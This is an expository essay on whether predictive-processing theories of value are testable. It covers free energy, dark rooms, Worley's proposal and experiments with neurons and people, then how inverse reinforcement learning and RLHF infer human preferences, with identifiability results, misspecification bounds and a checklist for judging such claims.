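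A model's predictions can be wrong once it specifies the hidden states, the preferences and the rule for updating beliefs. Even if they are right, other theories may make the same predictions. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, separates the predictions peculiar to the principle from those it shares with older ideas, such as Bayesian inference. If a brain can hold any belief, minimising free energy produces the same belief as Bayes' rule, so an experiment in which people update correctly supports both accounts equally.

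Predictive coding is a more specific theory of perception, in which higher levels of the brain send predictions down and lower levels send errors back up. In its basic form, a fully expected stimulus should produce little response. *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* (Bowman, Collins and colleagues, 2023) discusses cases where the most expected stimulus produces the largest response. Defenders can answer that the brain gives more weight to errors about expected stimuli because it treats them as more reliable. Bowman and colleagues point out that extra weight should also make the response earlier and faster-changing, so the timing of the response can test this defence. The defence is a good repair by Lakatos's standard because it makes a new prediction.

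Other repairs to the theory rule out fewer possible findings. Sprevak examines one that attributes apparent anomalies to differences in how the brain physically carries out different tasks. He warns that using this strategy without restraint could leave the theory "immunised" against contrary evidence.

### The dark room

If brains minimise surprise, people should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen to them. They don't.

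The usual reply is that surprise depends on the person's model. Her fixed expectations might give an hour of darkness and silence a probability of 2%, and an hour among other people a probability of 50%. The surprises are then 3.9 and 0.7 nats, so the dark room is the worse choice. Hunger makes it even worse, because her brain also predicts a well-fed body.

Predictive-processing accounts can explain why a person leaves a dark room by saying that he expects to be elsewhere. They can explain a hermit who stays in the dark equally well, by swapping the probabilities of being in the dark and being elsewhere. Unless someone measures these expectations separately from the behaviour, citing them only restates what each person does.

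Another reply, based on expected free energy, is that people also seek information, and a dark room soon has none left. This reply is more informative because the theory rewards learning rather than surprise itself. Television static is unpredictable but teaches a viewer nothing about the world, so the theory predicts that she will get bored with it. A piece of music that sets up a pattern and then breaks it should hold her attention longer. But the prediction about static holds only if the modeller doesn't treat each speck on the screen as a hidden state worth learning about.

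### Worley's proposal

In 2019 Gordon Worley proposed that minimising prediction error could serve as a foundation for human values. He hoped researchers could identify values from brain activity, instead of inferring them from behaviour, and use the result to align AI systems with what people want.

Worley describes the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each comparing its input with a prediction. A small error sends a positive signal up the hierarchy and a large one sends a negative signal, and "good" and "bad" are names for how those signals feel. He infers that hard-to-predict people seem creepy, that people feel a loss when familiar things change, and that mixed feelings arise when some control systems are satisfied and others are not. He also writes that familiar things feel good "by definition", which makes that claim untestable, though it would otherwise be his easiest to test.

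One of his readers objected that children and creative work can be unpredictable and good, while boring routines and solitary confinement are predictable and bad, and asked what would falsify the theory if these examples didn't. Another observed that any competent agent looks as though it likes predictability. Someone who has found four dishes she loves will keep ordering them, and an observer may conclude that she values familiarity when she only values the dishes. The same reader noted that programmers often improve reinforcement-learning systems by rewarding them for entering *unpredictable* states, because this makes them explore. Evolution may have favored the same kind of reward.

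The reader also objected that wanting and expecting affect planning differently. A woman who expects her train to be on time arranges a meeting for ten minutes after its scheduled arrival. If she only wants it to be on time, she allows more time. A theory that treats both states as predictions has to explain why they affect her plans differently.

Worley replied that many of the brain's predictions are fixed, or change very slowly, because evolution set them for survival rather than accuracy. They work like a thermostat's set point, which doesn't drop to match a cold room. To explain curiosity, he suggested that one control system monitors how much error the others produce. When they have produced too little, it sends negative signals of its own and the person becomes restless. He admitted that his explanations of such cases bordered on "just-so stories", since nobody yet had the evidence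 to check them.

Some readers thought that the reply gave up the theory. They argued that if a system changes the world to fit its model and never revises the model, the model is an intention, and calling it a prediction only causes confusion. Worley accepted "set point" as a clearer term. But many animals get far less sugar than their set points, so a set point treated as a forecast would be wrong for most of their lives.

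The mechanism was also a problem, because when engineers freeze one part of a network that learns to predict, the other parts learn to stop using its output rather than acting to make it come true. Another reader suggested that predictions of whole sequences might behave differently. Someone who recognises the opening of "Happy Birthday" is already predicting the next thirty seconds, so an error now can affect what she does later. This might answer the objection, but it can't be tested without a worked-out learning rule.

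### What would a set point rule out?

Without further restrictions, a set point can account for a behaviour and for its opposite.

| What the person does | Set point that would explain it |
|---|---|
| Eats the same lunch every day | Lunch should be familiar |
| Tries a new restaurant every week | Each week should contain some surprise |
| Stays in a dull job | Life should stay the same |
| Leaves a dull job | Work should be interesting |

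A theory that allows any of these set points has a restrictiveness close to zero.

A fixed set point for surprise rules out some behavior. Just as a system set to 20°C heats a building at 15°C and cools it at 25°C, a person with such a set point should seek novelty after a month of routine and routine after a month of upheaval. The level of surprise at which she switches should also be stable. An experimenter could estimate it by varying how predictable a series of films is, then forecast which of several holidays she will choose. Worley's suggestion about curiosity would fail if people who had just had plenty of surprises went on seeking them as eagerly as before.

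A fixed set point is implausible for some goods. Few people, for example, try to get rid of a pay rise because it takes their income above the level they expected. A defender could say that the set point rises with income, or replace it with preferences that assign more probability to higher incomes. The first change requires a rule for how quickly the set point moves, and the second is in effect a return to an ordinary utility function.

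### Advance predictions for neurons in a dish

The best quantitative prediction from the free-energy principle is about cultured neurons, which made no choices. Isomura and colleagues grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and used 32 of the electrodes to stimulate them. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half the stimulating electrodes followed the first source 75% of the time and the second 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Separating the sources is like picking out one voice when two people are talking.

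Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some mainly to the other. The researchers fitted a simple network model to the first ten sessions, calculated the free energy it implied, and used this to forecast the remaining 90 sessions without further data from the cells. Across 30 cell cultures, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100.

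The model also accounted for the effects of two drugs. One made the cells more excitable, which in the model corresponds to raising the prior probability that each source is on from 50% to 80%. The other made them less excitable, which corresponds to lowering it to 20%. Both changes disrupted learning in the model, as the drugs did in the cultured neurons. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the study the "most direct evidence yet" that cultured neurons perform this kind of inference.

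This was a real forecast, but it was tested only on later sessions from the same cultures, and each session repeated the same sequence of stimulation. The headline figures would be easier to judge beside a forecast that nothing changes after session ten. More importantly, the free energy in this model is mathematically identical to the network's cost function. A researcher who had never heard of the free-energy principle could derive the same learning rule from that cost function and make the same forecasts. The result supports the rule, but it can't show that free energy describes the rule better than the cost function does.

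In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues gave cultured neurons a way to influence their own stimulation, and so possibly show a preference, by connecting them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, predictable burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received several seconds of unpredictable stimulation. The free-energy principle suggests that the cells should act to avoid the unpredictable kind, and their rallies did get longer. But the two kinds of stimulation also differed in duration, so the cells may have been responding to that instead.

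### Tests on human choices

*The empirical status of predictive coding and active inference*, a 2024 review by Rowan Hodson, Marishka Mehta and Ryan Smith, found modest support for predictive coding, though models that only pass signals forwards can explain some of the same results. Most studies of active inference had fitted its models to people's behaviour to describe differences between individuals or groups. The models usually fitted reasonably well, but few studies had made the formal comparisons with rivals, such as reinforcement learning, that a test of the theory requires.

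In 2015, Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues compared surprise minimisation with utility maximisation. The theory that people minimise surprise about outcomes implies that they should pursue what they want and also keep their options open, favouring choices that leave a wider spread of possible outcomes. In a simple task with two options, surprise minimisation explained people's choices better than utility maximisation did. People also kept their options open in a second task where the outcomes had no stated value. The prediction that people keep their options open is more distinctive than most in the field, because ordinary expected utility assigns no value to variety itself. However, a utility function with an added taste for variety would predict it too.

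Shuo Zhang and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning more directly in 2025. They recorded the brain activity of twenty-five people who chose repeatedly between two options whose payoffs depended on the context. Active inference explained the choices better than the reinforcement-learning models did. But the researchers had fitted the models to these same choices, so the comparison didn't test whether the models could predict new ones. How much the result favours active inference also depends on which models it is compared with. A model based only on reward will explain choices badly whenever people explore to gain information, but with the right information bonus it would make exactly the same choices as the woman with the two heaters.

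*Prediction in action*, a review that aims to put active inference on an empirical footing, acknowledges the common criticism that the framework yields few distinct, falsifiable predictions. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) say that the history of predictive coding provides a framework for generating hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology. Those hypotheses concern how people make sense of the world, so confirming them would not establish what people want. INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration that tested active inference against two other theories, would not establish this either, because its subject is consciousness.

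Ordinary choices could provide a stricter test of active inference as a theory of value. Researchers could first offer people options with nothing to learn, which would show how strongly people prefer each outcome relative to the noise in their choices. One set of problems like the new heater would then show how much weight people give to information. With both quantities fixed, the model would have to predict choices in new problems where the amount to be learned is different. The researchers would need to register the list of hidden states in advance, since changing that list reversed the answer for the two heaters. They would also need a rival model that represents curiosity differently, such as by adding a bonus for options the person has rarely tried. That model would add the bonus to the old heater for someone who has rarely used it but already knows its odds, even though trying it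 would teach them nothing about how reliable it is.

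## Checking what value-learning systems assume about people

A reward learner and an active-inference agent can make identical choices between two heaters. A psychologist can leave open which of them better describes a person, but value-learning software has to act on one version of what the person wants. To choose that version, it relies on assumptions about how people turn their values into choices. Held-out choices can test some of these assumptions, but others have no effect on any prediction.

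### Two ways of learning from people

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a goal to act on. A program that has inferred how a driver trades speed against safety can plan a route on unfamiliar roads, where a program that only copies the driver has no example to follow.

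In learning from comparisons, people pick the better of two options, such as two chatbot replies or two short clips of a robot. Software then fits a reward model, which scores each option, so that the options people picked tend to score higher. Developers train the chatbot or robot to score highly on this model. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Both methods need a rule connecting values to choices. The usual one is McFadden's logit formula, with each utility multiplied by a consistency parameter, β:

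probability of choosing an option = e^(β × its utility) ÷ the sum of e^(β × utility) over all the options.

If two options differ in utility by 1, a person picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 99% when β is 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that learning from comparisons amounts to estimating a logit model with two options. When choices come in sequences, the utility of an action includes the rewards that could follow it, so the rule also assumes something about how well people plan.

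*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat β as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. These methods also tend to pool everyone's answers. Suppose half the people comparing two replies choose the first one 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The pooled figure is 50%, so the reward model gives the replies equal scores, as it would if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't reveal the mix of preferences behind such answers, and that finding it requires rankings of at least three options.

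### Opposite values, identical choices

Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. The table gives four explanations, all with coffee's utility set to 0.

| Explanation | Utility of tea | β | Chooses tea | What a helpful machine would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea | 1 | 1 | 73% | Tea |
| She likes tea half as much but chooses twice as consistently | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | Tea |
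| She dislikes tea and tends to choose what she likes less | −1 | −1 | 73% | Coffee |
| She has no preference, only a habit | 0 | Not used | 73% | Either |

The third row works because the formula depends only on the product of β and utility, which stays the same when both signs are reversed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this result. It describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, like the habit in the last row.

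Preferring the simplest explanation could favour the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing the signs of both takes very little extra code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Explanations like the habit are probably simpler than any realistic account of a person's biases. Someone could design a programming language in which the true explanation is very short, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains in any reasonable language.

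Hedging doesn't solve this problem either. If every reward function remains possible, whatever the machine does, it will fall short of the best possible performance under at least one of them by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply.

Few people would object to assuming that β is positive when someone orders a drink. It is harder to decide which particular choices are mistakes. A man who keeps smoking may value cigarettes more than his health, or he may be failing to do what he wants, and either explanation can fit everything he does if it is paired with a suitable planner. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions. Designers could try to build those assumptions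 into a system, but they would then be relying on people's judgements about choices as well as on the choices themselves.

### What held-out choices can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine is given what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could help it. Real software has data on only some of her choices, so new ones are useful. If someone offers the woman juice, the habit explanation can't predict what she will do until an analyst adds a habit for juice. An explanation that derives utilities from sweetness and caffeine does make a prediction, which may be wrong. But the reversed version of that explanation makes exactly the same predictions for every drink, price and area of life.

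New choices can't separate the first two rows of the table either, because reward trades off against consistency, as it does in fitted learning models. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if someone is noisier than the software assumes, the software infers smaller rewards. This does no harm when the software serves one person, because her outcomes keep the same order. But if it has to weigh her wishes against her neighbour's and assumes the same β for both, whoever chooses more consistently will seem to care more.

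Some other ambiguities shrink as situations become more varied. A man who walks to work through a park may like the park or may just be taking the shortest route, and the route he takes after his office moves could show which. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that combining observations from several environments can narrow down the reward function. The proof assumes that people choose according to a particular rule, so it doesn't help determine whether they do.

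### How much damage does a wrong assumption do?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the standard rules are all much simpler than the way people choose. One assumes perfect choices, another is the exponential rule, and the third assumes that people maximise their rewards plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. Errors in these rules matter a great deal if a machine is supposed to give someone what she wants, but they may not matter if it only has to imitate her, since a false account of her motives can still produce a good imitation.

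*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a person can behave almost exactly as the software assumes and still lead it to infer a badly wrong reward function. But the proof requires a bias that affects exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, and it is hard to see why a real person would have one.

The encouraging result limits the average error:

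average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

Here c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the reward parameters. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves that limit. The formula implies only that better models of people lower the limit. The error itself could still rise for a while, so the formula doesn't establish Hong and colleagues' conclusion that better models will steadily improve the inferred rewards. The result also requires "log-concavity", which roughly means that once raising a reward parameter starts to make an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

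They also ran a test with human data, in which ten people played a game about landing a spacecraft. Many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then inferred the position of the landing pad from the imitator's behaviour. They began by assuming a near-perfect pilot and gradually mixed in the imitator. The error in the pad's inferred position shrank as the assumed pilot became more like the imitator. This test was easier than improving a psychological theory of choice, because the software had to find only one number and each change moved the assumption directly towards the truth. Psychologists don't know in advance whether a change to their theory will bring it closer to the truth.

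In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward numbers. Their own measure ignores differences that never affect how a reward function ranks behaviours. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all behaviours the same way, and its maximum is 1. Using this measure, they find that very mild errors in the assumed rule can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

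A small example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose β is 1 and a woman's utility is 0.01 for one option and −0.01 for the other, so she picks the first 50.5% of the time. A slight error in the assumed rule leads the software to swap the two utilities. Each estimate is off by only 0.02, but the swap reverses their ranking, so a machine that always picks the option with the higher estimated utility will always pick the worse one for her.

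The mistake matters little if she hardly cares which option she gets, but the software can't determine whether she does, because her choices reveal only the product of β and utility. If she chooses very erratically, with a β of 0.01, the same 50.5% means that the options differ in utility by 2 instead of 0.02. An error in the assumed rule is therefore most likely to reverse someone's values when their choices are nearly even, and those choices don't show how much the reversal would matter to them.

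### Do people judge results or decisions?

Even if β is right, the software may be wrong about which quantity people compare. Most systems that learn from clips assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

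Suppose a van loses $1 with every move until it reaches its destination, five moves away. One clip shows two moves towards the destination and another shows two moves away. Each clip costs $2, so the sum-of-rewards model predicts an even split. But the van has three moves to go after the first clip and seven after the second. The total cost is $5 in the first case and $9 in the second, so the regrets are 0 and 4. With a β of 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

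Knox and colleagues taught people the payoffs in a delivery game of this kind, so the true rewards were known, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers fitted one number in each model, the scale of the rewards, and tested the models with tenfold cross-validation. The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual answer.

| Model | Average log score (lower is better) | Typical probability |
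|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model was more accurate, but neither model did much better than chance. Both were tested on randomly held-out answers from the same game, which is the weakest kind of hold-out.

The sum-of-rewards model would have another flaw even if it were accurate. Adding $2 to the reward for every move raises the totals for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the change. But a van that earns $1 a move, instead of losing $1, will do best by driving around forever.

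*SP3O* (2026) says that most existing work still uses the older assumption, and proposes a model between the sum of rewards and regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the assumption by comparing complete runs instead of clips. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model. They displayed each clip's regret or sum of rewards, trained people to calculate one of them, or reworded the question. Each approach brought answers significantly closer to at least one of the models.

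Researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another. People who had learned to add up rewards still followed that model more closely than untrained people did, but people who had learned to judge regret did not follow the regret model more closely. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the second group out.

Training people to follow a rule can make an assumption about their behavior more accurate, which is useful to an engineer. But a good fit after training is not evidence that anyone follows the rule naturally. The choice between these models currently matters less for chatbots, since most comparisons involve single replies, where the models largely coincide.

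### Do people plan as far ahead as the software assumes?

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people take all future rewards into account. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a model in which people look a limited number of steps ahead, with the number depending on the situation. In one task, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a busy road. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. Participants in both tasks chose from five actions at each step, and the researchers held out whole road layouts and traffic scenarios.

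The table adds a flat guess that gives each action a probability of 20%. Its log score is ln 5, or 1.61.

| Model | Crossing: log score | Crossing: top choice correct | Highway: log score | Highway: top choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat guess | 1.61 | 20% | 1.61 | 20% |
| Standard method | 15.67 | 55% | 4.42 | 63% |
| Limited, varying foresight | 1.58 | 65% | 1.51 | 72% |
| Direct imitation, no rewards | 0.95 | 69% | 0.62 | 79% |

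The standard method's top choice is correct reasonably often, but its log scores are far worse than those from giving every option equal probability, because it often gives almost no probability to what the person did. Limiting the foresight it assumes people have fixes most of this problem, but the new model's probabilities are still barely better than equal ones. A program that imitates people without modeling what they want predicts best on both measures.

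The comparison still supports the idea that foresight varies. A version that had the same components but fixed the mix of planning depths within each episode had log scores of 1.66 and 1.74. It is less clear that the new model has found people's real rewards. Its inferred rewards had an average correlation with the standard method's of 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task, so the change in assumptions affected the predictions more than the values. This might mean that the inferred values are robust or that both methods share an error. The data can't show which, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

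### The Deep Value Benchmark

Language models can also infer what someone wants from a few examples, without an explicit formula for how people choose. They still have to assume which features of those examples will matter in the person's next choice. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them are family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she values understanding her options, or that she wants a family doctor.

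Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test around this ambiguity. It has two stages:

1. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. The preferred option always combines the same value with the same surface feature, such as avoiding harm and formal language. The rejected option combines another value with the opposite feature, such as justice and informal language.
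2. The model predicts a new choice in which the features have changed places, so that avoiding harm now comes with informal language and justice with formal language.

The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.50. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 0.30 over about 105,000 predictions, and all scored below 0.50.

| Condition | Share of predictions that follow the value |
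|---|---|
| 5, 20 or 40 examples | 0.30–0.31 |
| Model reasons step by step first | 0.25 |
| Model told to follow the underlying value | 0.33 |
| User's preferred value is tradition | 0.51 |

Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Unclear wording doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because people who were told which value a user preferred picked the option that expressed it in 91% of 200 trials. This check doesn't show how often people would have worked out the value from the examples.

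The benchmark measures what a model assumes about people rather than how accurately it predicts their choices. In the first stage, the value and the surface feature predict every choice equally well, so the examples don't favor either. A real user's next choice could show which one predicts better, but these users are invented and make no further choices. Therefore, 0.30 is a failure only if people's values guide their choices more reliably than their tastes in style do. That is plausible for medical decisions and less so for choosing a writing assistant. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and that real values and surface features rarely coincide perfectly. The result is most useful as a warning about examples that happen to share an irrelevant feature, since adding more of them made no difference.

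### A worked test

In an invented test, two models use the exponential rule with a β of 0.5, and in both, every dollar adds the same utility. They differ only in that the second has a loss aversion of 2, meaning that losing a dollar counts twice as much as winning one. The researchers fixed all these numbers in advance. The models fit a set of choices among gains equally well, because loss aversion has no effect when nobody can lose anything.

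To separate them, the researchers need a gamble that could bring either a gain or a loss. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fitted versions of prospect theory to the choices of people and language models, notes that gambles with only losses can't distinguish loss aversion from β, since doubling either has the same effect. The researchers therefore offer 100 new people a coin flip that wins $12 or loses $10. Turning it down has a utility of 0.

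- **Without loss aversion**, the coin flip is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 1. The predicted acceptance rate is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5 × 1)), or 62%.
- **With loss aversion**, it is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 20 = −4. The predicted rate is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.5 × 4)), or 12%.

For any positive β, the first model predicts a rate above 50% and the second a rate below it, so the test doesn't require the exact value of β. Suppose 35 people accept. The log-likelihood under the first model is 35 × ln 0.62 + 65 × ln 0.38, and the other models' log-likelihoods are calculated the same way. As in Stahl's experiment, a value closer to zero is better.

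| Forecast | Predicted acceptance | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No loss aversion | 62% | −79.9 |
| Loss aversion of 2 | 12% | −82.7 |
| Flat guess | 50% | −69.3 |

The results were 16 times as likely under the model without loss aversion as under its rival. But that model still predicts them much worse than a 50-50 guess, and it is wrong about what most people do. A machine that adopted it would accept the bet on behalf of its users, although 65 of the 100 people refused. Chance is unlikely to explain either model's error, because it would normally move the result by less than ten percentage points.

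An analyst can now adjust the models to predict the observed 35%, either by setting loss aversion to 1.45 or by keeping it at 2 and lowering β to about 0.15, perhaps on the grounds that people choose less consistently when they might lose. Both adjustments were made to fit the result, so the result doesn't support either one. For a coin flip that wins $20 or loses $10, the first predicts that 80% will accept and the second predicts 50%, so offering that flip to another 100 people could distinguish them. But reversing the signs of β and every utility leaves either model's predictions unchanged, so no number of people could distinguish a model from its reversed version.

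### A checklist for readers

When someone claims that a system has learned what people value, these questions are worth asking:

- Did the developers fix the model, including β, before anyone collected the test choices?
- What did they hold out: random answers, new people, or a new kind of choice?
- Did the rival models make clearly different predictions for those choices?
- Did the winner also beat a flat guess, and how far behind a theory-free predictor was it?
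- Did anyone train or prompt the people to choose in the way the model assumes?
- Whose answers did the developers pool, and could an average be hiding opposite preferences?
- Which assumptions could change without changing a single prediction, and what evidence other than choices supports them?
- What would the machine do to its users if one of those assumptions were wrong?
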